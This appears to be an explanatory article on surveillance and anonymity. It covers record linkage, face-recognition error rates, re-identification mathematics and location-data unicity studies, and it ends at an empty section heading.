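# Can Individuals Still Hide from Machine Surveillance and Tracking?

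## What it means to hide, and who is looking

Machine surveillance is the use of sensors, stored records and software to observe people, identify them and follow where they go. Most of the data comes from things people use or pass for other reasons, such as phones, bank cards, cars, shop cameras and web browsers. Before these existed, tracking someone's movements meant sending a person to follow them, which was too expensive to do to many people at once. Now the records accumulate whether or not anyone is interested yet, and a search can begin long after the event. How well someone can still hide depends on who is searching and on which of three situations "hiding" refers to.

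A person can be unobserved, like someone who walks in a wood without a phone, meets nobody and leaves no record. A person can be observed but unidentified, like a woman filmed by a station camera whose operator doesn't know her. Or a person can be identified but not found. A court may have the name, photograph and birth date of a man who owes child support, while its letters come back from an address he left last year.

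These protections fail separately. An observer who matches the woman's face to a passport photograph learns her name but may still not know where she is tonight. Evidence about hiding is therefore easy to misread. A laboratory test of face recognition is evidence of whether an observer can name the person in a picture, but hardly any evidence of whether the police can then find that person.

### The records of an ordinary day

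Nora Lind, an invented example, has a phone that connects to cell towers from the moment she wakes on a working day. Her mobile carrier keeps a time-stamped record of each connection. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court ruling on police access to phone locations, describes how detailed location records can be. Carrier records in an earlier case held an average of 101 location points a day and placed the phone within a sector of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Google's Location History, which over 500 million people had switched on, logged a phone's location about every two minutes, to within some 20 metres, and could indicate which floor of a building it was on. In July 2025 Google moved those logs from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer police demands for them. Weather, fitness, fast-food and ride-sharing apps also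 collect locations, and some of that data reaches governments through the advertising trade (ad-based surveillance).

When Nora drives to work, her car may send data to its manufacturer if it is a recent model, and roadside cameras that read number plates send their data to the police or a private operator. When she buys petrol, the station owner records her on video, and her bank and the card network record the purchase. At lunch she reads the news, and the website and its advertising partners log the visit. They can recognise her browser by a cookie or by its fingerprint, the combination of settings and hardware traits that distinguishes it from others. *AI and Spying*, by the security technologist Schneier, points out that email, messaging and social-media companies have a record of whom she talks to, and that her e-reader's supplier has a record of what she reads.

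In the evening, Nora complains about her employer on a forum, under a username. The forum's owner holds her account details, and anyone can copy the text. Meanwhile, a friend posts a photograph of their dinner. Nora did nothing to make that record and may never learn of it.

### How two records become one

Nobody in this account has a record of the whole day, but the separate records can be joined through linkage. Two records that agree on enough facts probably describe the same person, so whatever is in either of them becomes known about that person. The facts used to match records are called quasi-identifiers, which identify nobody alone but can do so in combination. Suppose a hospital releases a list of visits without names.

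| Birth date | Sex | ZIP code | Reason for visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1988 | F | 00101 | depression |
| 14 March 1988 | M | 00101 | broken wrist |
| 2 September 1961 | F | 00102 | asthma |

The town also sells its list of voters.

| Name | Birth date | Sex | ZIP code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora Lind | 14 March 1988 | F | 00101 |
| Paul Reyes | 14 March 1988 | M | 00102 |
| Ida Novak | 2 September 1961 | F | 00101 |

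Nora shares her birth date with Paul, and her sex and ZIP code with Ida, but only one row in the hospital records and one in the voter list match her on all three. By linking those rows, a stranger can infer why Nora went to hospital. The inference could be wrong if another woman in the same ZIP code has the same birth date but never registered to vote, because the visit may be hers.

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that that doubt would seldom protect anyone. She bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) calculated that two sexes, five ZIP codes and a century of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, while the list held only 54,805 voters. She then used 1990 census counts to estimate that ZIP code, sex and full birth date were likely to single out 87 per cent of the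 US population. The figure fell to 53 per cent when she replaced the ZIP code with the town, and to 18 per cent with the county. Less precise data therefore helps, but still leaves many people identifiable.

### Crowds, galleries and errors

Nora's protection depends on how many other people fit the same facts. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, call this group the anonymity set, the people among whom an observer cannot pick her out. The set differs between observers. A stranger with the hospital list may see dozens of women who could be Nora, while her sister, who drove her there, sees only one. The set normally only shrinks, because observers learn and seldom forget, though Pfitzmann and Hansen allow that false information can leave an observer less sure than before. Even a large set does little to protect someone who was already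 the likely suspect.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, turn this into a score. They compare an unknown person's record, the probe, with a gallery, the set of known people. If four people in the gallery share the same facts, a guess among them has a 25 per cent chance of being right. Average that chance over all *n* people in the gallery and the result is the correctness, κ:

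κ = (1/*n*) × Σ 1/(size of each person's anonymity set)

The members of each set contribute a total of 1 to this sum, so κ is the number of sets divided by the number of people. If a gallery of ten splits into a group of four, a group of three and three people who resemble nobody else, it has five sets and κ is 50 per cent. Because κ is an average, it doesn't show that those three people have no protection, while each member of the group of four escapes three times in four. κ falls as the gallery grows, at a rate that the paper's scaling law predicts from the entropy of the facts (roughly, how much they vary between people) and one other parameter.

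All of this assumes that the unknown person is somewhere in the gallery. That is closed-set identification, such as finding which of 200 employees wrote a memo. A street camera poses an open-set problem. The police may hold 50,000 mugshots, but most passers-by are in none of them, so the right answer is usually "nobody". As *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) explains, face-search software does not give that answer on its own, because it always returns the most similar face in the gallery. A search for an absent person therefore returns the wrong person, and police have made false arrests based on such results.

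The usual remedy is a threshold, a similarity score below which the system gives no name. The US standards institute, NIST (2021), tests face-search software with a threshold of zero, which it calls "investigation", and with a higher threshold, which it calls "identification".

Suppose a system receives 100 photographs, 60 of people in its gallery and 40 of strangers. It offers a name for 50 of the 100 and is right 45 times.

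- Precision, the share of the names given that are right, is 45 out of 50, or 90 per cent.
- Recall, the share of all targets whom the system names correctly, is 45 out of 60, or 75 per cent.
- The 5 wrong names, all of which fall on strangers here, are false positives: 12.5 per cent of the strangers.
- The 15 people in the gallery whom the system failed to name are false negatives: 25 per cent of the targets.

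With a lower threshold, the system might correctly identify 54 of the 60 targets but also mistakenly flag 16 of the strangers. Recall would rise to 90 per cent and precision would drop to 77 per cent. Fewer fugitives would escape through false negatives, but a false positive can put a passer-by in a cell for the night.

Bhatta and colleagues propose a further check using the other photographs on file of the top-ranked person. If the match is genuine, those should rank near the top too. In one of their tests, with mugshot-quality images, when a second photograph of the top-ranked person came second, the person being searched for was in the gallery about 85 per cent of the time. But they ran equal numbers of searches for people who were in the gallery and people who were not. If only one search in ten were for somebody in the gallery, the figure would fall to about 39 per cent.

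### The pursuers

An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows who is using the system and what other resources they have. The rough comparison below covers the five kinds of pursuer that matter here.

| Pursuer | Data | Budget | Legal powers | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | App, browsing and purchase records on millions of people | Large, but tiny per person | None to compel; relies on terms of service and on buying data | Little for any one person |
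| Stalker | Personal knowledge, mutual friends, public posts, data for sale | Small | None | Often very great, for one person |
| Police force | Own files, cameras, company records | Limited, and shared among cases | Warrants and arrest, under court review | As long as the case has priority |
| State security service | All of that, plus intercepted messages and hacked phones | Very large | Broad, often secret | Years |
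| AI agent (a language model that carries out a many-step task by itself) | The open web and whatever its user supplies | The price of computing | Only those of its user | Until the user stops paying |

Each of them threatens a different kind of hiding. An advertiser can show Nora the right advertisement using only a pseudonym, such as an advertising ID. It doesn't need her name and has no reason to come to her house. A stalker usually knows the name already and wants the address. Stalkers also start with quasi-identifiers that no company could easily buy. An acquaintance may know someone's age, sex, ZIP code and the rough reason for a hospital visit, and *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* examines whether those details are enough to find the person's medical record in a state database. An AI agent adds labour more than access, so it matters most to pursuers who were short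 of labour.

Labour used to be the main expense of tracking someone. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, priced 28 days of tracking by US federal agents, using figures from 2009 to 2013. A covert tail with five cars cost $275 an hour, or $184,800 in all. A GPS device on the suspect's car cost $240 for the same period. Location data from the phone company cost between $30 and $2,800, depending on the carrier. Bankston and Soltani add that as the number of targets grows, the cost of tracking each one approaches zero.

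Their sums leave out the time people spend going through the results and the cost of equipment, which can strain a police budget. Detroit's police paid $622,000 for a cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a phone tower to locate phones, according to Ankney, in *Big Brother Is ... Tracking You*. Texas Policy Research's *When Surveillance Outpaces the Constitution* puts the price of four Texas police vehicles with such equipment at about $4.5 million.

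### Dragnets and hunts

A dragnet starts from a place, a time or a pattern of behaviour and collects everyone who fits. A hunt starts from a name. *Chatrie* arose from a dragnet. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and the police had witnesses and video but no suspect. They obtained a "geofence" warrant that required Google to disclose the phones within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. Google supplied data on 19 users, without names. The police narrowed the list to nine and received two hours of those users' movements, inside the circle and outside it. They then chose three, and Google gave their names. Prosecutors charged one of the three, Okello Chatrie, whose phone had headed for a residential area straight after the robbery. Leaving out the names was thin protection by that stage, since a track that leads to someone's home is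 itself a quasi-identifier. (Unicity is the measure of how often a few such points single a person out.)

The police had examined the movements of 18 people besides the man they charged. The digital-rights group EFF notes that the circle covered over 70,000 square metres of a busy area. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The U.S. Supreme Court held in June 2026 that obtaining such location data, even for a short period, is a "search" under the Fourth Amendment. It left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid, so the ruling does not end the practice.

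*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) began as a hunt. The police already suspected Timothy Carpenter of a string of shop robberies, and they ordered his carrier to hand over seven days of his phone's locations. In a hunt like this, the pursuer already knows whom to look for and can wait for a single mistake. In a dragnet, the pursuer knows what was done but not who did it, and much of the risk falls on bystanders. The two can overlap. When Detroit's police used their simulator to look for one phone, Ankney writes, the device also collected the locations of hundreds or even thousands of passers-by.

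### Spying and surveillance

The pursuits described so far rely on where people were and what they did. Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, calls this surveillance and distinguishes it from spying, which captures what people say. A private detective hired for surveillance reports where the target went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while one hired to spy plants a bug and reports the conversations.

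Schneier argues that the internet made only the first of these jobs cheap. Phones and payment cards produce logs that a computer can search retrospectively and without a named target. His example is a search for every pair of phones that approached each other, switched off, and switched on again an hour later while moving apart. Recorded speech still needed somebody to listen to it, so the number of available listeners limited mass spying. He argues that language models remove that limit because they can summarise conversations, sort millions of them by topic and identify who gives instructions to whom. Bankston and Soltani's cost estimates left out the time it takes to make sense of the collected data.

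He offers no error rates. He concedes that the tools miss important things and get others wrong, but replies that people do too, and that software improves quickly and runs in millions of copies. This reply is fair on cost but weaker on accuracy, because one of the searches he imagines, for everyone plotting a crime, is an open-set search through a population in which almost nobody is plotting one. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would produce 1,000 false suspects in a city of a million.

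## Mathematical models of crowd size, error and time

Each fact that a stranger learned about Nora Lind shrank the group of people she could be. Information theory measures that shrinkage in bits, and each bit halves the group. A fact that is true of a share *p* of the population carries −log₂ *p* bits. Privacy researchers often say that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth, because halving 8 billion people 33 times leaves about one (2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion).

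A primer by EFF uses population figures from 2007 to calculate how many bits of identifying information different facts about a person provide. A birthday without the year provides 8.5 bits, and a person's sex provides 1 bit. Living in ZIP code 40203, a part of Louisville, Kentucky, with 452 residents, provides 23.8 bits. The total is 33.3 bits, slightly more than the 32.6 needed to single out one person in the world population of the time, so an observer with these three facts can probably identify the person. The bits can be added only because the facts are independent. A star sign provides 3.6 bits by itself, but none to an observer who already knows the birthday.

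### Uneven crowds

The same three facts would reveal much less about the identity of someone in Beverly Hills. ZIP code 90210 had 21,733 residents, so knowing that someone lived there provided only 18.2 bits of identifying information, and about 30 residents would share any given birthday and sex.

Averages hide differences in how much each person reveals. Low Entropy's *Entropy and Privacy Analysis*, a blog post about proposals for online advertising, uses an example of 100 people split into two groups. If each group has 50 members, learning which group someone belongs to reveals 1 bit of information. If the groups have 99 members and 1 member, the average falls to 0.08 bits, which looks like better privacy. But the person alone in a group reveals 6.64 bits, enough to pick out one person in 100.

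The 33-bit rule also assumes an observer with complete files on everybody. The mathematician Terence Tao (2012) guessed that an intelligence agency might need 50 or 60 bits to identify someone, and a patient person with a search engine perhaps 100. ITIF (2011), a Washington think tank, called the slogan nonsense but didn't dispute the basic idea.

Rocher and colleagues' correctness score, κ, counts correct guesses instead of bits. If ten people fall into anonymity sets of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4, an observer who guesses at random within the right set would, on average, identify both people in sets of one, two of the four people in pairs and one of the four in the largest set. That is five people out of ten, so κ is 0.5.

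By this measure 33 bits are too few even when the traits are perfectly even. Suppose that a trait sorts people at random into 2³³ equally common types. Some types will hold two or three people while others stay empty. For *n* people and *h* bits, the supplement by Rocher and colleagues gives

κ = (2^*h* / *n*) × [1 − (1 − 2^−*h*)^*n*]

With 33 bits and 8 billion people, κ is about 0.65, so the observer would misidentify about one person in three. Raising κ to 0.99 would take about 38.5 bits.

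### The scaling law

Most tests of identification methods use a few hundred or a few thousand people, but a pursuer may have to search millions. Because κ is the number of anonymity sets divided by the number of people, predicting it for a larger gallery requires predicting how often a newcomer will resemble nobody already there. Rocher and colleagues model this with a Pitman–Yor process, in which each newcomer either starts a new set or joins an existing one, with a better chance of joining a large set.

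The process depends on two parameters. Entropy, *h*, is the average number of bits that the facts carry. Tail complexity, γ, describes how the rare types are distributed. At γ = −1 there is a fixed number of equally common types, at γ = 0 the rare types thin out quickly, and at γ = 1 there is a long tail of rare types, so new ones keep appearing as the crowd grows. With 40 bits of entropy and everyone in the world in the gallery, κ is 99 per cent at γ = 0 but 45 per cent at γ = 1. When both kinds of model were fitted to 400 complete datasets, the average error in κ was 19 percentage points using entropy alone and 1.7 using both parameters.

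To use the law, a researcher measures κ in at least two small galleries. A computer then finds the values of *h* and γ that best fit those measurements, with extra weight on the larger galleries, and the resulting curve gives κ for any larger crowd. In the paper's example, a method names 99 per cent of people correctly in a gallery of 100 and 80 per cent in a gallery of 1,000. The law forecasts about 21 per cent for a gallery of 10,000, whereas a second drop of 19 points would give 61 per cent.

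A simplified version shows why the fall is so steep. If the method could distinguish only about 2,150 equally common types of people, hardly any people in a group of 100 would share a type, but some in a group of 1,000 would. A group of 10,000 would include nearly all the types, and 2,150 types divided by 10,000 people is again about 21 per cent. Nearly every person added after that would share a type with people already in the group, and the method could not tell them apart.

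Rocher and colleagues checked the law against 476 curves. Exact matching, which relies on fixed facts such as a birth date, supplied 400 of them, 250 from census, survey and browser data and 150 from synthetic data. Another 18 came from sparse matching, which uses a few points from a long record, such as some of the apps on a phone. The last 58 came from published tests of machine-learning methods, which work from noisy material such as faces or prose. They fitted the law to the smaller galleries in each curve and compared its forecast with the result for the full gallery. They left out curves that were still close to 0 or 100 per cent at the sample size. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points.

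| Sample, as share of full gallery | Exact | Sparse | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| 1% | 12.2 | 10.4 | 18.3 |
| 0.1% | 29.0 | 32.6 | 23.4 |

The law's forecasts are good for galleries ten times larger than the test. An exponential curve, which NIST has used for the same purpose, missed by 12 to 18 points when fitted to the same 10 per cent samples. With 0.1 per cent samples, picking a number at random between zero and the last measured value missed by 29 to 35 points, and the law was only slightly better.

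### What scales and what collapses

Rocher and colleagues applied the law to four methods. They projected that three would have similar success in a crowd of 100: Google's face-recognition system FaceNet, a method that identifies phone users from the pattern of their contacts, and one that identifies authors from their writing style. Success rates for the last two fall sharply once the crowd exceeds 100 to 1,000 people. FaceNet's declines so slowly that, according to the law, it would identify 62 per cent of all 7.53 billion people from one photograph each. The fourth method, simple browser fingerprinting, would identify 75 per cent of 4 billion devices.

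The worldwide figures are loose estimates. The face data stopped at a million people, about 0.013 per cent of humanity, and forecasts from 0.1 per cent of the face galleries were already off by 21 points. The contrast between the methods is more reliable than either percentage, because the measured curves have different shapes. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* raises the same problem for current software, since official benchmarks go up to 12 million faces while some services search hundreds of millions. The authorship result applies to one tool that learned from style, and language models can also match a person's topics.

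A collapse in κ protects people only against a pursuer who has to search the whole crowd. Someone who suspects that a forum post came from one of 50 colleagues has to compare only those 50 people, and the style-matching tool still works well at that size. Narrowing a city of a million to 1,000 candidates by other means reduces the information the pursuer still needs by about 10 bits.

The model has other limits. Its mathematics strictly covers only exact matching, and Rocher and colleagues justify extending it to faces and prose by how well it fits the data. It treats people in the gallery as random draws from one population, and it doesn't allow for targets who disguise themselves. Even a method with a κ of 99 per cent may always fail on the same minority. With a long-tailed trait, the number of unique people keeps rising as the population grows, even while κ falls, so a bigger crowd hides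 ordinary people better but does little for very unusual ones.

### A million passers-by

A street camera runs an open-set search, so the chance that an alert is right depends heavily on how many wanted people walk by. Suppose a million people pass and 100 of them are wanted. The system catches 90 per cent of the wanted people and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of the others.

| | Alert | No alert |
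|---|---|---|
| Wanted (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Not wanted (999,900) | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 alerts are correct, a precision of 8 per cent. This example uses the maximum false-alarm rate that College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) recommends for most British police deployments. Actual rates can be far lower. London's Metropolitan Police reported 0.0003 per cent across more than three million faces, according to BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, and at that rate the million passers-by would produce three false alarms. False alarms increase roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist, according to National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

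A low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee that most alerts are right. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The alert count doesn't show whether no wanted person walked past or the system missed those who did.

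The choice of error measure is disputed. At Oxford Circus in 2020, cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one. The false alerts amounted to 0.08 per cent of faces but 88 per cent of alerts. Big Brother Watch complains that the police make the system look more accurate than it is by quoting errors per face. *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), from OSAC, a US forensic-science standards body, objects that counting only alerts ignores everyone the system correctly did not flag. The rate per face gives a passer-by's risk of a false alert, while an officer deciding whether to stop somebody needs the rate per alert.

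### A second check

A second sensor could remove nearly all the false alarms if its errors were independent of the camera's. Suppose that, like the camera, it flags 90 per cent of wanted people and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. If the police stop only people flagged by both, they stop 81 wanted people and one innocent person.

Human reviewers are less accurate and less independent. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), 801 untrained people each judged 12 pairs of high-quality portraits. Nine pairs showed strangers whom commercial algorithms had mistaken for each other, and three were genuine matches. The reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches made at the algorithms' most lenient setting and 21 per cent of those made at the strictest. They accepted only 67 per cent of the genuine matches.

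If those rates held in the street, the reviewers would accept 85 to 210 of the 1,000 false alarms and 60 of the 90 correct alerts. Precision would rise from 8 per cent to between 22 and 41 per cent, but 40 wanted people would get away instead of 10.

These reviewers are more likely to perform at the worse end of that range. A stricter setting produces fewer false matches, but those that remain are closer look-alikes. A camera system compares each passer-by with every face on the watchlist. If the list has 10,000 faces, keeping false alarms to 0.1 per cent of passers-by means allowing about one false match in 10 million comparisons, a stricter setting than any in the experiment. However, Edakoth and colleagues picked the hardest pairs at each setting, and they expect trained examiners to do better.

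Their reviewers did not know what the algorithm had decided, whereas police operators do. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports that volunteers who received only the machine's verdict shifted towards answering "match" and became overconfident on difficult pairs. Mueller and colleagues also cite evidence that people and algorithms tend to err on the same faces. In an earlier experiment they describe, participants missed a quarter of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when only a tenth were. Human review may therefore work worst when the system is accurate, because false alerts are then rare. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* gives haste as another reason for reviewers to defer to the machine.

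### A year in hiding

The ten wanted people whom the camera missed have escaped detection once. If each pass carried an independent 90 per cent chance of detection, one wanted person in 100 would get past two cameras, and one in 1,000 would get past three. Similarly, someone with an independent chance *p* of being found each day stays hidden for *t* days with probability (1 − *p*)^*t*.

If fugitives each have a 1 per cent chance of being found on any given day, half will be found within 69 days and fewer than 3 in 100 will still be hidden after a year (0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.026). With a daily chance of 0.1 per cent, 69 per cent would stay hidden for a year, but under 3 per cent would stay hidden for ten years. An even chance of lasting ten years requires a daily risk of about 1 in 5,300. Risks from different sources also add up. A fugitive who faces five independent risks of 0.1 per cent a day, say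 from cameras, a phone, a bank card, a car and an acquaintance, has a 16 per cent chance of lasting the year.

All this assumes that the risk is the same for every person on every day, and that the outcome on each day is independent of the others. The results change a lot when the risk varies.

| Daily chance of being found | Still hidden after a year |
|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 3% |
| 1.9% for half the people, 0.1% for the other half | 35% |
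| 1%, halving every three months | 18% |
| 0.1% for everyone | 69% |
| 0.1%, doubling every three months | 25% |

The second row starts with the same average risk as the first, but many more people stay hidden because most of the careful half are not caught. Almost all of the careless half are. After a year nearly everyone still hidden belongs to the careful half, so the rate of capture falls even though nobody's own risk has changed. Staying hidden for a long time therefore suggests that a person was hard to find from the start. It doesn't show that hiding becomes safer with practice. The third row resembles a case that goes cold, and the last resembles one in which the pursuer learns more each month.

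One person's chances of being recognised on different days can also be correlated. If a camera fails to recognise a man because the police have a poor photograph of him, it will probably fail again the next day, so treating each pass as independent overstates his risk of being recognised. He loses that advantage all at once if the police get a better photograph.

Repetition can also defeat protections that work well on a single record. Low Entropy warns that the random noise engineers add to data to mask individuals may protect less when a system keeps releasing results. Suppose an app adds a random error of about a kilometre to a user's home location every night. If the errors are independent and unbiased, averaging the locations from 100 nights cuts the typical error to about 100 metres.

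Storing recordings further links a person's risk of being identified on one day to the risk on other days. If a camera fails to recognise a man on 200 days and the operator keeps the recordings, better software can later search them all and produce a record of where he usually goes.

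## Studies of location records

Researchers have obtained phone carriers' location records with the names removed and measured how many times and places they need to know for a person to single out that person's record. They call this measure unicity.

Let S(*u*) be the set of points in person *u*'s record, where a point is a place and a time. Pick *m* of those points at random, call the selection P, and count the people whose records contain all of P. Unicity is the probability, for a randomly chosen person, that the count is one:

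U(*m*) = Pr[ (number of people *v* with P ⊆ S(*v*)) = 1 ]

Here is a dataset of four people with three points each.

| | 8:00 | 13:00 | 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | station | office | gym |
| Paul | station | office | park |
| Ida | station | school | gym |
| Sam | harbour | school | park |

There are twelve ways to pick a person and one of their points. Only one of these, Sam's morning at the harbour, fits nobody else, so U(1) is 1/12, or 8 per cent. There are also twelve ways to pick a person and two points, and eight of those single the person out. Nora's office and gym fit only her, for example, but her station and office also fit Paul. U(2) is therefore 67 per cent, and U(3) is 100 per cent. Nearly all the places are shared, but combinations of them are rare. If the data recorded both the office and the school only as "town centre", Nora and Ida would have identical records and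 U(2) would fall to 25 per cent.

### Crowd size and precision

*Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, introduced unicity, the share of people who can be singled out from a few known points. It measured unicity in 15 months of records from 1.5 million phone users, which gave the hour and antenna of each call or text. Four random points singled out 95 per cent of the users. Unicity fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution, so recording places or times ten times less precisely would reduce it by only about a fifth.

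A sample of a million and a half people is still small compared with a country, and someone who looks unique in it may have a double outside it, a person whose records match on the same points. *Unique in the shopping mall*, by de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, found that four points from card records singled out 90 per cent of 1.1 million people. Khaled El Emam, a specialist in anonymising health data, raised this objection to the paper and estimated that the figure for a population of about 22 million would be 1 per cent. The concern is legitimate, because if everyone in a country of that size had exactly one double, a sample of 1.1 million would contain a twentieth of the population, and 95 per cent of the people in it would look unique although nobody was.

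Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, replied that real populations don't consist only of unique people and exact pairs, as El Emam assumed. They proved that this assumption always gives the lowest unicity that the sample allows. They then tested his method on three months of phone records for a million people. In a sample of 200,000, two location points were enough to single out 86 per cent of people, from which the method predicts 30 per cent for the full million. The measured figure was about 70 per cent, rising to 98 per cent with four points.

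For larger crowds they had to extrapolate. Their model simulates phone users who each move among ten connected antennas, and it estimates four-point unicity among 60 million people at 93 per cent. Unicity falls more slowly as a crowd grows, so extending the decline measured near one million people in a straight line must underestimate unicity in larger crowds. They used this method to calculate a minimum for 60 million people of 22 per cent with four points and 87 per cent with five.

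The range from 22 to 93 per cent is wide, and the model probably overestimates unicity. Adding people can only lower unicity, yet the model gave about 99 per cent for 20 million people, slightly more than the 98 per cent measured for one million. The calculation of the minimum also assumes that people move independently, which couples and families don't.

*There goes Wally* (Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2018) used the records of more than 30 million customers of one network, so it did not need to extrapolate, but the records covered only one working day. A single point at the finest precision typically excluded 99.999 per cent of the records, which would leave about 300 people. The table shows the share of users who were singled out when more points were used.

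| Time known to within | Place known to within | Points | Singled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 200 m | 4 | 95% |
| 5 minutes | 1 km | 4 | 92% |
| 1 hour | 200 m | 4 | 35% |
| 1 hour | 200 m | 10 | 81% |
| 5 minutes | 25 km | 10 | 64% |
| 5 minutes | 125 km | 10 | 25% |
| 1 hour | 125 km | 10 | 1% |

The figure in the third row is well below the 95 per cent that de Montjoye and colleagues found with hourly data. The crowd in the third row was 20 times larger, and all four points came from the same day, when many people's hourly positions are just home and work. In a record that covers 15 months, the points usually fall on different days, and another person would have to match them on every day. So El Emam was partly right. A large crowd protects someone from an observer with a few rough sightings from one day, but much less from an observer with ten sightings or sightings spread over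 months.

Some people are easier to single out from location records than others. Pyrgelis and colleagues compared users whom three location points always singled out with users whom three points almost never did. On the day studied, the first group had visited 17 places on average, and the second group between five and six. Points from quiet places or working hours made people easier to single out than points from busy places or the night.

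### A disguised city

Some publishers of location data try to hide the place and the date as well as the names. YJMob100K, a public dataset of the movements of 100,000 people in Japan over 75 days, replaces map coordinates with cells on an unlabelled 200-by-200 grid, and dates with day numbers from 0 to 74. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi, 2026) shows that both replacements can be reversed.

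They identified the city by counting the people in each part of the grid and comparing the pattern, in eight rotated and mirrored orientations, with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. Nagoya matched best by a clear margin, with the grid flipped and rotated by 90 degrees. They then shifted the grid over the map in small steps until the match stopped improving.

Weekly activity patterns revealed the dates. In residential areas, some days had sharp commuting peaks and others did not. The days without them were weekends and five apparent public holidays, four Mondays and a Tuesday. Only one period in the Japanese calendar between 2015 and 2024 fits that pattern. It begins on 15 September 2019, and the Tuesday was the holiday for the new emperor's enthronement. Crowds at an exhibition centre also matched the dates of six events there, including a motor show.

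When the observer knew the exact grid cell and half-hour, one point singled out about 13 per cent of the 100,000 people, two points 97 per cent and three points nearly everyone. With less precise knowledge of the time, two points singled out between 75 and 90 per cent. Recovering the real places and dates did not change these figures, because relabelling places and days leaves every combination as rare as before. The real places and dates matter to an observer with outside information, such as a dated photograph of someone at the motor show, who needs to know which cell and day to look up.

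### Trips without owners

Publishers of cycling and travel data sometimes delete the pseudonym too, so that nobody can link one person's trips. Ströbl and Kapp (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, wrote software to link them again. It first joins two trips if the second is the only one that leaves soon afterward from where the first ended. It then looks for likely homes, where trips start in the morning or end in the evening, and groups the trips that share one. Finally, it merges groups that share an unusual destination, such as a partner's flat.

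In a test on 1,186 trips by 74 people in Berlin and 5,101 trips by 73 people in Beijing, an attacker who knew four random points from a person's trips used software to collect the rest. The software's F-score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 when both are perfect, was 0.72 for the median person in Berlin but only 0.28 in Beijing. It was much more accurate for the most exposed quarter of people. For a typical member of that quarter in Berlin, it found 18 of the target's 21 trips and wrongly included one other. In Beijing, it found 75 of 113 and wrongly included 22 others.

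These groups are small, and a whole city's trips would include many more that could be mistaken for the continuation of someone else's. But many of the participants were students or Microsoft employees whose movements overlapped, which made them harder to tell apart than 70 people picked from across a city. In Beijing, people who went to places few others visited were the most exposed.

Ströbl and Kapp also cut between 100 and 300 metres off both ends of every trip, a common privacy setting in fitness apps. The median score fell by 0.15 in Berlin and rose slightly in Beijing.

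### From a unique record to a name

A unique location record doesn't include a name, so an observer needs outside knowledge that ties part of it to a known person. Pintér (2024), in *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, describes a case in New York, where the city's taxi records became public. Paparazzi photographs of celebrities often showed the cab's number, which was enough to look up the ride.

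Unicity rests on the assumption that the observer has several correct points, drawn at random from the record. Real observers tend to have patchier knowledge, mostly of the places a person goes every day. An employer, for instance, usually has its employees' home and work addresses. In Nagoya, those two places alone singled out 68 per cent of people, and adding a third regularly visited place raised the figure to 91 per cent. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a lower figure from earlier research, in which the two most-used phone towers identified up to 35 per cent of users.

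The person being sought may also be missing from the data. A carrier that serves a third of a country's phones has no location records for most of the population, so even if only one record matches, it may belong to someone else.

Krumm (2007), in *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, tested whether GPS records could be used to find drivers' homes and names. He analysed the tracks of 172 drivers, all Microsoft employees or members of their families, who drove with GPS receivers he lent them for at least two weeks. His most accurate method for finding homes took the median location of each day's last stop before 3 a.m. Half of its estimates fell within 61 metres of the true address. He then submitted each estimate to a free online directory that returned the nearest listed name. With the best methods, he identified nine of the 172 drivers, about 5 per cent.

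Most of the failures came from the address lookup rather than the location data. Even with the addresses that the drivers themselves had given, Krumm found the right name for only 33 per cent. The directory had no entry for 43 per cent of the addresses and a different name for 11 per cent, and another 13 per cent were in buildings with several homes. The 5 per cent figure therefore reflects the limits of one free directory in 2007 as much as the drivers' privacy, and a search that draws on more sources can do better. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) report that AI agents named 18 of 43 volunteers from simulated traces built around their real addresses.

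### Noise, totals and switching off

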